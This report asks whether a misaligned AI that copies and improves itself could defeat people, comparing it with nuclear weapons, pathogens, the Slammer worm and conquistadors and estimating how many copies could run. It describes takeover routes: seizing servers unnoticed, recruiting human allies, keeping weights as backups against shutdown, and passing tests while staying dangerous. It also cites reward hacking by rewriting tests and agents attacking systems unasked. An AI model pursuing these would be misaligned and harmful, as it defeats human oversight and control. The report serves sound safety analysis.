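# Self-copying and self-improving AI: how it differs from earlier technologies, and whether a conflict with it could be won

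## The argument and its terms

A superintelligence is an AI system that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. No such system exists yet. Some researchers argue that if one did exist, and its aims clashed with human ones, people would lose the conflict and be unable to recover. Their reasons are that software can copy itself, that a system good at AI research could build its own successors, and that the same system might solve scientific problems that people have been unable to solve. They say no earlier technology did all this while pursuing aims of its own.

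Different writers lean on different parts of the case, but its steps are roughly these:

1. An AI system has aims that conflict with human ones, and it acts on them. (Motive)
2. It can multiply, because a program will run on any suitable machine that holds a copy of it. (Capability)
3. It can improve itself, by building better AI systems that build better ones in turn. (Capability)
4. It can invent, which means solving open problems in science and engineering, weapons included. (Capability)
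5. These abilities remove what people have relied on against earlier dangers: time to adapt, a single place in which to contain the threat, and an opponent whose ability stays fixed. (Capability)
6. So if the conflict starts late, once the system has these abilities and hardware that people cannot switch off, people cannot win it. (Conclusion)

Researchers can count an AI system's copies, time it on research tasks and check its proofs, but they can't inspect the aims of a system that hasn't been built. The rest of this report therefore mostly examines capability and assumes a conflict of aims.

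### Terms

A model, such as the one behind a chatbot, consists of a very long list of numbers called weights. Developers set these numbers through training, a long computation that adjusts them until the model performs well. The weights are then stored in a file, and anyone with a copy of that file and the right chips can run the model without training it again.

Training an AI system takes far more computing power than running a copy of it. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky compares this to Windows, which cost Microsoft far more to develop than it costs someone to run at home. By the estimates he uses, the computing power that trained the first human-level system could then run several hundred million copies of it for about a year.

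Compute is the hardware, and the operations performed on it, that training and running a model both require. The same chips can train a new model one month and serve customers the next. Extra compute also improves a finished model's answers. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes large gains in mathematics, software engineering and science from letting models work through more intermediate steps before answering. Someone with a fixed number of chips can therefore run more copies of a model or let each copy work longer on each problem.

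A copy is one running instance of a model. If a thousand people talk to the same chatbot at once, they are in effect using a thousand copies, which a company started from the same weights. Self-copying (or self-replication) means that an AI system sets up a working copy of itself on other hardware without human help.

An agent is a model that acts in steps towards a goal, using tools such as a computer or the internet. While a chatbot can describe some televisions, an agent told to get a great one at a great price might search the shops, write to sellers and haggle. This example comes from Cold Takes' *Why would AI aim to defeat humanity*, where Karnofsky uses "aim" to mean making choices and plans that tend towards one kind of outcome, as a chess program aims at checkmate, without implying any feelings.

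An AI system is misaligned when its aims conflict with those of the people it ought to serve. For example, a company that wants working software might train a coding agent by rewarding it whenever the tests pass. If the agent learns to rewrite the tests, they will pass even though the software is broken.

Recursive self-improvement means AI systems building better AI systems, which in turn build better ones. Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026) reports that some companies use the term for any feedback from AI into model improvement, and others only for a fully autonomous loop. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, points out in the same article that for years people have used one generation of models to write code for the next. Recursive self-improvement can continue without speeding up, but an intelligence explosion requires each round of improvement to come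 faster than the last.

### Why the abilities would matter

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has worked on the issue for two decades, makes the case at length in *The Problem* (2024). *The Problem* separates whether a misaligned superintelligence would have reason to disempower people from whether it could. On the second question, MIRI's researchers regard a superintelligence as at least equivalent to a small nation of brilliant scientists working around the clock at ten thousand times human speed, which would get through about two hundred years of scientific work a week. They expect it to win because it would have better technology, as a modern army would against an eleventh-century one.

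They acknowledge that experiments take time however fast the experimenter thinks, so technology would not arrive ten thousand times sooner. They argue that a fast thinker would plan and simulate each test at length, as engineers do for a space probe, and would favour tiny machines or engineered microbes because experiments with them are quick. That may be right, but it is a forecast about engineering with no measurements behind it, and much of their argument about invention depends on it.

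Speed also reduces the time people have to respond. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of MIRI's founders, making a version of this argument. He argues that if recursive self-improvement makes a system's capability grow fast by human standards, plans that depend on people reacting to AIs and restraining or punishing them will probably fail in the long run. People usually learn to handle a dangerous technology by having accidents and fixing the causes. They have less opportunity to do this with an opponent that grows stronger between accidents.

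Karnofsky reaches a similar conclusion in his Cold Takes essay without assuming superintelligence. He supposes only that AIs have roughly human skills, rival humanity in number, and coordinate against people. He compares this to a vast and growing population of skilled humans on another planet trying to bring down civilisation over the internet.

The usual reply is that people could unplug the servers. Karnofsky accepts that this would hinder the AIs, and that if their intentions became obvious, people could attack or shut down the few areas where most of the servers are. So in his scenario the copies first have to get hold of computers that are safe from shutdown, perhaps by having human allies rent them, or by taking over part of a company's servers while everything looks normal from outside. The word "late" in the conclusion matters because, until the copies have such hardware, there is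 still somewhere to contain them.

Another reply is that many companies and governments will have AI, and that their systems would hold a rogue one in check. Karnofsky thinks this fails if the AIs side with one another, because the outcome would then depend on the total strength of AIs against the total strength of people. His response rests on a large assumption about the AIs' motives, though the argument is supposed to be about their capabilities.

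The motive step rests mainly on instrumental convergence, the claim that most aims give a reason to seek power. MIRI's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ*, which refers readers to Steve Omohundro's work on "basic AI drives", says that almost any goal would favour self-improvement, rationality, keeping the original goal, acquiring resources and self-protection. An agent cannot finish its task if someone switches it off, so shutdown is an obstacle even if the agent does not fear death. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) likewise says that self-improvement makes success more likely for nearly any end goal. Sceptics answer that a system would have no incentive to improve itself unless someone gave it one. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) presents that objection and the standard response, that any goal that a better system would reach faster provides the incentive. The response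 works for an agent that plans far ahead and has upgrades available, but it does not establish how strong the incentive would be relative to whatever else the system had acquired in training.

### What "unwinnable" means

A conflict is unwinnable if nothing people could do after it starts would restore their control. People often confuse the claim that a conflict would be unwinnable with two related claims.

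The claim that a conflict with AI would be unwinnable does not imply that such a conflict is likely. Karnofsky argues only that an AI attack could succeed, and sets aside whether AIs would ever attack. Somebody could accept his argument and still think that careful training makes an attack very improbable. An unwinnable conflict might also be avoidable, because the definition covers only what happens once the conflict has begun. MIRI's researchers hold one of the bleakest views in the field, and even they think that a worldwide, enforced halt to building superintelligence could avert the catastrophe.

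The other claim is that the conflict would end in extinction. Karnofsky's definition of defeat covers killing everyone, but also enslavement and forcible containment, which people could survive. MIRI's leadership goes further and puts the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments step in soon and aggressively. Defeat implies extinction only with extra premises about what the winner would do with the planet. MIRI's premises are that people could threaten the system by building a rival to it, that air, water and sunlight are useful for almost any project, and that the waste heat of a fast-growing machine industry could make the Earth uninhabitable within months. In the last case, people would die as a side effect, even without a conflict.

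### Where the idea comes from

Scientists were studying self-copying machines before AI had a name. *From Idea to Reality*, a history of attempts to design such machines, credits almost all of the theory to the Hungarian-American scientist John von Neumann, who developed it in the late 1940s and early 1950s. At a symposium in Pasadena on 20 September 1948, he described an automaton with a coded instruction and a mechanism for copying it. He compared the instruction to a gene and called the copying "the fundamental act of reproduction", in a passage quoted in History of Information's *John von Neumann Compares the Functions of Genes to Self-Reproducing Automata*.

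More broadly, von Neumann argued that ordinary machines are simpler than the factories that make them, so complexity falls at each step, while living things reproduce and seem to grow more complex without limit. *Von Neumann and Natural Selection* describes him as looking for a threshold of complexity above which machines could also reproduce and grow more complex without outside control. The machine in his construction does not need to be intelligent or have an aim.

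I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime code-breaking, added intelligence to the argument. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, usually cited as 1965), he imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion", and people would never need to invent anything again. Good attached a condition, often omitted when others quote him, that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. He was not pessimistic about such a machine, and his paper opens with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine."

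Good moves quickly from better machines to an intelligence explosion, and critics have challenged that step. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017) uses a Bayesian model, in which an agent revises its probabilities as evidence comes in, to argue that there are important limits on how much an agent can improve its predictions through self-modification alone. A system that could also obtain more chips and data would have other ways to improve. Bengio and colleagues find it plausible that progress up to 2030 will slow or plateau, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically if AI begins to speed up AI research.

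People who build AI now voice the same worry. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026), the head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote that recursive self-improvement was starting to happen across the industry and, if left unchecked, could exceed people's ability to understand and control the systems. He feared that within 6–12 months a swarm of misaligned agents might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, from November, he argues that the size of the risk depends heavily on the choices of developers and governments. He proposes speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and does not conclude that people would lose.

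### Which evidence bears on which step

To judge whether this combination of abilities is new, we can compare AI with historical cases, most obviously nuclear weapons, pathogens, computer worms and industrial tools. Researchers can test self-copying directly by giving a model access to other machines in a controlled setting and watching whether it sets up a working copy. They can then use estimates of the world's chips to calculate the maximum number of copies that could run. They study self-improvement with growth models, which express Good's feedback loop as equations, and by measuring how much faster research goes inside AI companies when AI does part of it. AI results on unsolved problems provide some evidence about its ability to invent, although proving a theorem differs considerably from developing a working weapon.

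There is less evidence about motive. The closest is the incidents of 2026, in which AI agents attacked systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Those incidents also give some idea of how quickly people notice and respond. No experiment can test the conclusion that people could not win. Researchers instead use models of war and bargaining, written scenarios such as the one by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, and expert judgement to work out what would follow from assumptions about a conflict that nobody has observed.

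## Comparison with nuclear weapons, pathogens, computer worms and industrial tools

The claim that AI differs from every earlier technology is partly a claim about history. Here is how some older dangers and tools compare with the AI systems that the argument describes:

| | Copies itself? | Improves itself? | Chooses aims? | Invents countermeasures? | Needs people to keep it running? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
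| Nuclear weapons | No | No | No | No | Yes, to build, maintain and fire them |
| Pathogens | Yes, inside a host | Only by mutation and selection | No | No, though they evolve resistance | Not as caretakers, but human diseases need human hosts |
| The Slammer worm (2003) | Yes, within seconds | No | No | No | Yes, it runs on computers and networks that people maintain |
| Iron, railways, ordinary software | No, people use them to make more | Only with people doing the designing | No | No | Yes |
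| AI systems in the argument | Yes | Yes | Yes, or at least pursues aims nobody gave it | Yes | At first; researchers dispute for how long |

The entries in the last row are assumptions, because that row describes something nobody has built. The other rows record what has happened. Today's AI systems fall somewhere between the last two rows.

### Joy's line between bombs and replicators

A nuclear weapon can destroy a city, but it is destroyed in the process, and people must build any replacement. Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, used this to distinguish old dangers from new ones in *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), an essay for Wired magazine. He wrote that "A bomb is blown up only once", whereas robots, engineered organisms and molecule-sized machines could copy themselves and get out of control.

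Joy also noted that building a nuclear weapon took rare materials and closely guarded information, and that biological and chemical weapons usually took large programmes. He expected the new technologies to need only knowledge, which would put them within reach of small groups. He also expected companies to develop them for profit, so governments couldn't keep the work inside a few national laboratories. He thought the situation in 1945 had been simpler, because military and commercial nuclear work were reasonably separate and the radioactivity from a test was easy to measure. Even so, a plan for international control went to the United Nations in 1946 and failed, and the Soviet Union had its own atomic bomb by 1949.

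Joy had little faith in defences. Eric Drexler, whose books had made nanotechnology famous, had proposed protecting the planet with a sort of immune system of tiny machines. Joy replied that nothing could stop such a system from attacking the biosphere. He instead proposed "relinquishment", an agreement not to pursue certain kinds of knowledge, and cited the United States' unilateral decision to abandon biological weapons as a precedent.

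Joy thought a breakthrough would quite likely make molecular assemblers, machines that build things molecule by molecule, possible within twenty years. More than twenty-five years later, nobody has built one. He also thought intelligent robots might be possible by 2030, which is still an open question.

Joy's distinction also can't rest on self-replication alone. He grouped biological weapons with nuclear weapons as older technologies, even though microbes copy themselves, because turning microbes into weapons took a large organisation. The worst accident he described, in which tiny replicators reduce the biosphere to dust, requires no intelligence or aim. His essay supports the argument's step about copying more than its claim that people would face an opponent able to plan against them.

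### Pathogens and the Slammer worm

Pathogens copy themselves and change as they spread, but they don't plan. Joy mentions bacteria that became resistant to antibiotics and malaria parasites that became resistant to several drugs at once. A drug kills the susceptible microbes, the few that happen to survive multiply, and eventually the drug stops working. To a doctor this can look like an enemy inventing countermeasures, but microbes don't prepare for a drug that people are still developing.

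Smallpox copied itself for centuries and killed enormous numbers of people. Vaccination eventually eradicated it, because the virus had no way to work around a planned campaign. Copying and evolution therefore don't make an opponent unbeatable. But an AI that can plan could prepare for such a campaign, which makes a large difference to whether people can win.

Computer worms, programs that spread from machine to machine without anyone's help, copy themselves much faster. Slammer, also called Sapphire, began spreading on 25 January 2003. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) estimated in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds, give or take a second, during the first minute. At that rate, one infected machine would become more than 65,000 after sixteen doublings, in a little over two minutes. Growth slowed after about three minutes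 because the copies sent so much traffic that they clogged the networks, but the worm still reached more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes and infected at least 75,000.

The researchers got these figures by monitoring parts of the internet, including an unused network at the University of Wisconsin that logged every packet it received. They saw 74,856 infected addresses in the first half hour, which they treat as a lower bound.

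Slammer spread quickly because it was small and didn't wait for replies. Its code was 376 bytes long, about the length of a few sentences of English, and fitted into one network packet. Each infected machine sent copies of this packet to random internet addresses. Any machine that received one while running the faulty version of Microsoft's database software was infected and began sending packets too. Code Red, a worm from 2001, had to wait for a reply from an address before sending its code there, and the number of machines it infected doubled about every 37 minutes.

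People responded quickly by ordinary standards, and within an hour many sites were blocking Slammer's traffic, which was unusually easy to recognise. The blocking relieved the networks but did not limit the spread, because the worm had already infected almost every machine it could. Microsoft had released a patch months earlier that protected any machine on which it was installed.

In a second article, *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003), the same researchers reported that the worm's author had made two mistakes in the code that generates random addresses, so each copy could reach only a fraction of the internet. Every copy carried the same mistakes. A programmer could have corrected them, but the worm could not change its own code. It also had no other way into a computer once people had patched one flaw and blocked one channel.

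A worm with no intelligence can spread faster than people can react, and Moore and colleagues concluded that defences against such worms have to work automatically. Slammer's speed doesn't carry over directly to AI, because a model's weights take up far more space than one packet and the receiving machine needs suitable chips. Controlled tests of whether AI models can copy themselves are a better guide than Slammer's 8.5-second doubling time.

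Joy had written in 2000 that replication on a computer network was a nuisance that could at worst disable a machine or take down a network. Slammer itself did no more than that in 2003, and it carried no code for causing damage. But other services depended on the networks by then, so airlines cancelled flights, part of Bank of America's cash machine network failed, and emergency operators in Bellevue, Washington, lost the use of their terminals.

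### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think it is a mistake to look for what makes AI unlike every other technology. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they compare it to electricity and the internet, which transformed the world but remained tools. They expect AI to keep progressing and its effects to arrive over decades, with people in control throughout. They present this as the median outcome rather than a certainty.

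Much of their case is about how slowly people put inventions to use. For nearly forty years after Edison's first central generating station, electricity did little for measured productivity, because factories gained little until their owners redesigned the buildings and the way people worked in them. In AI, AlphaZero, a program that learns chess by playing against itself, needed only hours to get better than any human. Self-driving cars also improve through repeated practice, but their development took more than two decades because each round happened on real roads, where mistakes could kill people.

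Both examples concern technology that spreads because people choose to use it. Slammer spread in ten minutes without anyone's consent. A hostile AI system copying itself onto computers it had broken into would not have to wait for people such as factory owners to adopt it. But the self-driving example is relevant to invention, where even MIRI's researchers accept that experiments take time.

Narayanan and Kapoor also object to the idea of superintelligence. They say the important property is power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. People today have much the same bodies and brains as their distant ancestors, yet they can alter the planet's climate because they have better knowledge and tools. Narayanan and Kapoor count AI among those tools, so they think an AI system should be compared with people who have AI to help them. They doubt that the AI system would be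 meaningfully more capable than those people in most areas that matter.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. Researchers such as those at MIRI think that a sufficiently capable system will get power whatever people do, so they concentrate on making sure it has the right aims. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop it from getting power, by giving each system access only to what its task requires, monitoring it, and building in automatic cut-offs like the circuit breakers that followed the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010.

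This is a serious answer to the argument, since even the AIs in Karnofsky's scenario must first get hold of hardware that people can't shut down. But it works only if the restrictions hold against a system looking for ways round them. Narayanan and Kapoor think defenders have the advantage, since they can inspect a system from the inside and use other AI to check it. They regard deception, in which a system behaves well in tests and badly later, as an engineering problem. Much of their confidence comes from the way organisations try a technology on minor tasks before trusting it with important ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible stole them, its owners would shut it down long before they trusted it with anything important. But a system that could tell when people were testing it might pass the easy jobs and still be dangerous.

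Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and research could show whether it is. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. That figure reflected uncertainty about the asteroid's path, which further measurements resolved. The comparison is good, though it also shows that a speculative risk can be worth investigating urgently. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to make reducing this uncertainty a goal in its own right. They oppose drastic measures such as restricting powerful AI to a few holders, because that would concentrate power and make society less resilient if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

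They also think nuclear power is a better analogy for AI accidents than nuclear weapons. Countries raced to build bombs, but there was no comparable race to build power stations, because an accident would hurt the country that had it and the public pushed back. However, they explicitly leave out military AI, which they say may suit the weapons comparison better, and this is a large omission for predicting how a conflict would go.

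*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply by researchers at the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, disputes six of Narayanan and Kapoor's theses, including that advanced AI will spread slowly, that control can be enough without alignment, and that people can set speculative risks aside.

### Iron, railways and the "self" in self-improvement

Narayanan and Kapoor, like Thickstun, note that AI already helps to build AI. They expect automation to increase gradually, without a single moment when recursive self-improvement arrives. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI but was writing in a personal capacity, developed a similar point in *Iron Makes Iron*, a November 2026 post on Hyperdimensional.

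Ball distinguishes two kinds of recursion. In weak recursion, a technology is an important input for making more and better versions of itself. Iron Age smiths used iron to make more iron, railways carried the materials for laying more railway, and programmers write software with software. Ball thinks it is harder to name a technology that didn't develop this way than one that did. In strong recursion, a technology plans and carries out the development of its successor on its own. Ball says that, as far as anyone knows, this has never happened. Even people don't do it. Each generation adds to what the next one can learn, but parents don't design better brains for their children.

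Ball wrote the post after METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. He asked who specifies the tasks. He suspects that human researchers usually do, working towards goals set by human managers, so he sees plenty of evidence for weak recursion and almost none for strong recursion.

Ball's employer has a commercial interest in using AI for AI research, and he opposes a ban on doing so. But he supports putting outside evaluators inside the largest AI companies, and he thinks that letting AI control the development of its successors with little or no human oversight would be a bad idea, however useful it was. He also agrees with the people he is criticising that strong recursion would be new, but disagrees with them about whether it has begun.

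Only strong recursion would let a system keep improving during a conflict. Weak recursion needs people's cooperation, which they would presumably withdraw once they realised they were fighting the system they were helping to improve. The system would then be stuck at roughly the level it had reached, as Slammer was stuck with its author's mistakes. But weak recursion could already have made the system very capable by then. Ball thinks weak recursion could bring faster progress over the coming year or so than anyone has yet seen, along with greater risks in fields such as chemistry and biomedicine.

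The limit of weak recursion is also hard to define. A researcher who designs every experiment is clearly in charge of the work. If she only asks for a better model and approves the result, the AI has done nearly all the planning, although a person still specified the task.

In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a Tech Policy Press article, Salvaggio (2026) asks what the "self" in self-improvement refers to. He points out that many recent gains, especially in mathematics and coding, came from training that rewards a model when a program verifies its answer. Something has to produce that reward signal and change it when it stops being useful. He thinks models can't yet do this well across all parts of their own development.

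He also doubts that more copies would help as much as people suppose, because copies share the same training and so add less variety than the same number of human researchers would. Salvaggio compares the result to a microphone picking up its own loudspeaker, with the sound looping until only noise is left. As evidence he cites an experiment from the summer of 2026, in which researchers gave AI agents the questions behind unpublished human papers. The agents managed the engineering, but they ignored feedback and kept using approaches that plainly weren't working.

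One experiment with 2026 models can't show what later ones will do, but the question of what counts as the "self" in self-improvement will remain even when its results are out of date. A single model doesn't improve itself when developers train a successor, because the successor is a different set of weights. If the self is a company, including its staff, chips and models, it does improve itself, but so did any steelworks that used its own steel. The argument that self-improvement sets AI apart from earlier tools requires a system that contains no people and can still judge whether its changes are improvements.

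### Conquests as precedents

None of the older technologies in the table had aims, but human opponents do, so some writers on AI look to the history of conquest. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, used three cases to argue that a small force can sometimes take over large parts of the world quickly. He wrote that he was not a historian and that the cases were suggestive but proved nothing about AI.

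Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannon, and within about two years he had taken the capital of an empire of several million people. Francisco Pizarro arrived in Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers and captured the emperor by ambush. Afonso de Albuquerque, usually with about a thousand Portuguese soldiers, had seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean by 1513, in several battles against enemies with more cannon. Kokotajlo thinks their technology was better, but not by enough to explain these victories. He guesses that the rest was strategic and diplomatic cunning learned from earlier conquests. If so, an AI system might be able to win by being somewhat better than its opponents at several things, without vastly superior weapons.

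Matthew Barnett and others raised the obvious objection that disease helped the conquistadors. Kokotajlo at first conceded the point, adding that such conquests might happen only in times of chaos and disruption, but he withdrew the concession after reading three long histories. His follow-up post, *Predictions questions about conquistadors*, gives some of his reasons: smallpox also ravaged Cortés's allies in the city-state of Tlaxcala, and Cortés had ruled Mexico for several months before it arrived. But Cortés had ruled by holding the emperor hostage, and by Kokotajlo's own account this ended in a revolt in which the Spaniards lost many men fighting their way out of the capital. Smallpox swept the country before they retook the city.

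Pizarro's success is no easier to separate from disease, because the Incas were in the middle of a plague and a civil war when he arrived. Plague played no part in Afonso's success, so his case is the least affected by this objection. But it is also the least like a takeover, because he was trying to hold ports, not conquer whole empires.

The other objection is that local allies did most of the fighting. By Kokotajlo's figures, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native warriors at the final assault, so roughly one per cent of his army was Spanish. According to the Oxford University Press blog (2021), Tlaxcala gave him tens of thousands of seasoned warriors, knowledge of the country, food and a safe place to retreat to. The historian Matthew Restall makes the allies central in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, and the Publishers Weekly reviewer summarises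 his view as being that the conquest was in many respects a civil war between natives.

Kokotajlo acknowledges that the Spanish had local allies, and counts winning them over as part of Spanish cunning. According to ICT, a Native American news outlet, Restall, however, treats the story that the Aztecs lost to superior communication and cunning as another myth, and blames disease, political rivalries and Spanish steel. In his account, the Tlaxcalans were pursuing their own interests against an old enemy and did not need to be tricked into the alliance.

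Cortés's 500 men did not defeat the Aztec Empire by themselves, and an AI system with no human helpers would be in a much weaker position than he was. But the Tlaxcalans had good reasons for allying with the Spaniards, and the Spaniards still ended up in charge and later broke their treaties with them. Kokotajlo suggests picturing an AI conflict in the same way, as people with AI advisers against people without them, in which the advisers end up as the real rulers.

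These cases can refute general rules. Cortés is a counterexample to the rule that a force must be stronger than everyone else combined before it can take over, although he needed smallpox and Tlaxcalan allies to succeed. The Slammer worm is a counterexample to the belief that people will always have time to react. Precedents can also suggest conditions to check, such as whether the attacker can find allies. They can't be used to estimate how likely an AI system would be to win, because no past opponent combined the abilities in the last row of the table. Even for conquests, estimating the odds would require counting the expeditions that failed. Kokotajlo says that the conquistadors had few failures, but he chose his cases by starting with two famous successes and looking for a third.

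## How many copies could run, and what copying would add in a conflict

Cortés landed with about 500 men and had to recruit the rest of his army in Mexico. An AI system could build its army by running more copies of itself. Each copy would start with everything the model had learned in training, so the main cost would be the chips to run it on.

### Why a model is cheap to copy

Models read and write text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To write one token, the computer passes through the model's weights once. This takes about two arithmetic operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition. Training on a token takes about six, because the computer makes the same pass and then does twice that much work to calculate how each weight should change. *ScAn-Bench* (2026) uses this count for language models. *Hugging Carbon* (2026), which estimates the emissions from training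 AI, gives five to eight as the usual range and uses six.

Researchers usually call the weights parameters when they count them, so the two rules are:

- Training takes about 6 × parameters × training tokens operations.
- Writing one token takes about 2 × parameters operations.

The computing used to train a model could therefore generate three times as many tokens as the training text contained. The number of parameters cancels out. For example, *UberWeb* (2026) lists two Qwen3 models, with 1.7 billion and 8 billion parameters, that were both trained on 36 trillion tokens. The larger model took nearly five times as much computing to train, but it also needs nearly five times as much to generate each token, so the computing used to train either model could run the same number of copies of that model.

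Suppose developers train a model on 30 trillion tokens. The same amount of computing could generate 90 trillion. If each copy generates 10 tokens a second without pause, that is 9 trillion seconds of work, or about 285,000 copies running for a year. If the training took 100 days, the cluster could generate those tokens in another 100 days by running about one million copies at once. It could keep them running for as long as it had power.

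According to *Counting AGIs*, an article that compares such estimates, Open Philanthropy researcher Tom Davidson used the same method to estimate that OpenAI could run about 300,000 copies of GPT-4. His figure is lower mainly because his assumptions imply only about 10 trillion training tokens.

One million copies is probably too high an estimate for a real cluster, because chips run less efficiently when generating text than when training a model. Each new token depends on the one before, so the chips spend much of their time fetching data from memory. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, assumes that chips achieve about 40% of their maximum speed in training and 10% when serving users. That would reduce the estimate to about 260,000 copies.

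### Karnofsky's several hundred million

Karnofsky's 2022 estimate of several hundred million copies running for a year is about a thousand times higher. For that estimate, he assumes that training the model takes 10³⁰ operations and running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations a second. He gives both numbers in a footnote to his Cold Takes essay and adapted them from Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report on the computing that transformative AI would need.

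The computing power he assumes for each copy is enough to run a model with five trillion parameters at 10 tokens a second. The table compares his assumptions with what it would take to train a model of that size on 30 trillion tokens.

| | Trained on 30 trillion tokens | Karnofsky's assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Operations to run one copy for a second | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁴ |
| Operations to train the model | 9 × 10²⁶ | 10³⁰ |
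| Copies that the training compute could run for a year | about 285,000 | about 317 million |

The whole gap comes from how much training Karnofsky assumes for a model that takes so little compute to run. To use 10³⁰ operations on a model of this size, developers would need about 33 quadrillion tokens, roughly 1,100 times as many as in the example. He also assumes that running the model takes about a tenth of the compute in Cotra's central estimate. Using her figure for running the model but keeping his for training would reduce his answer to about 30 million copies. But he notes that using her central assumptions throughout would raise it, since they also imply a much larger training run.

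Nobody could have done such a run in 2022. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, cites a 2023 estimate that all the world's AI hardware could perform at most 3 × 10²⁹ operations a year, so the run would have occupied all of it for more than three years. But Karnofsky was imagining a system built around 2036, and his training budget is plausible for that date. *Counting AGIs* extends a projection by the research group Epoch AI and finds that the largest possible training run would pass 10³⁰ operations in 2034.

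It is less clear that developers would spend that budget on a model so cheap to run. They have some reason to, because extra training is paid for once, whereas a larger model costs more every time it is used. More reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by making many attempts at a task, would also raise the training cost without making the model larger. The ratio could therefore rise well above the example's, but hundreds of millions of copies would require a very different balance between training and running costs.

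### How much work a copy does

Models often use far more tokens than a person would need for the same job, so a copy writing 10 tokens a second may not finish sooner than a person, even though *Counting AGIs* puts human typing at about 1.2 tokens a second and reading at about 5.3. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, from October 2025, reports that GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and one million tokens on software tasks that took people an hour. At 10 tokens a second, a copy produces 864,000 tokens a day, so it would need between one and nine days to do what a programmer does in eight hours. On such tasks, a million copies would replace about 110,000 to 1.1 million people.

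Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had enough hardware to run about seven million "digital workers" on tasks that AI could already do, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. The interval is wide partly because nobody knows how many of a model's tokens equal one hour of human thought. The same uncertainty affects any claim about the size of an AI "population", including Karnofsky's.

In September 2026, Anthropic said that about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on its most-used internal platform at any one time in August, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* gives the number as over 30,000. This is about 3% of the million in the example, but it covers only one platform and leaves out Anthropic's customers. An agent may also write much faster than 10 tokens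 a second. For comparison, Epoch AI put the combined staff of all the leading AI companies at around 10,000 in 2025.

### Chips and power

The world's supply of AI hardware also limits how many copies could run. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* estimates that this supply is equivalent to around 20 million H100s, Nvidia's leading AI chip of 2023 and 2024. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If an AI system seized all these chips and ran them at Dean's 10%, it could run about 100 million copies of a model that uses a trillion parameters for each token, at 10 tokens a second each. If the model used ten trillion parameters for each token, the system could run about 10 million copies.

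A single company has far less than this. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, about a twelfth of the 20 million. Its chips needed 1.9 gigawatts of power, enough for roughly 1.5 million American homes.

Karnofsky expects the copies to earn money, rent more hardware and research ways to run more copies on the same chips. The research could bring results quickly, since better software needs no new factories. But the supply of chips would limit how much hardware the copies could rent. Dean forecast in 2025 that the world's stock of AI chips would grow by a factor of about 2.25 a year, and that limited capacity for packaging chips and making their high-speed memory would hold back growth. In November 2026, Epoch AI said demand for AI chips still exceeded supply. In a conflict lasting weeks, the copies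 would have to use existing chips, and most of those would have owners or paying customers who would notice losing them.

### Speed and backup

The same chips can run many slow copies or a few fast ones. In Dean's example, 1,000 specialised chips of a kind he expected in 2027 could run 440,000 copies of a ten-trillion-parameter model at 45 tokens a second each. If each group of ten chips instead worked together on a small batch, the chips could run only 1,000 copies, but each would produce 1,350 tokens, or about a thousand words, a second. Each copy would be 30 times as fast, but total output would fall by more than 90%.

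Fast copies would be most useful in a conflict fought entirely on computers, where they could, for example, find a new way into a network while its defenders were still discussing the last one. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, expects millions of instances working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, but adds that the physical world, or the software they use, may respond too slowly for them to benefit fully from that speed.

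Backup is a simpler advantage, and a human army has no equivalent if it loses its best general. MIRI's FAQ made the point about backup for emulated human brains, which people could back up for "a kind of immortality" and copy to work on many problems in parallel. Switching off a server stops the copies running on it, but if the weights file exists elsewhere, a person or another copy can start more.

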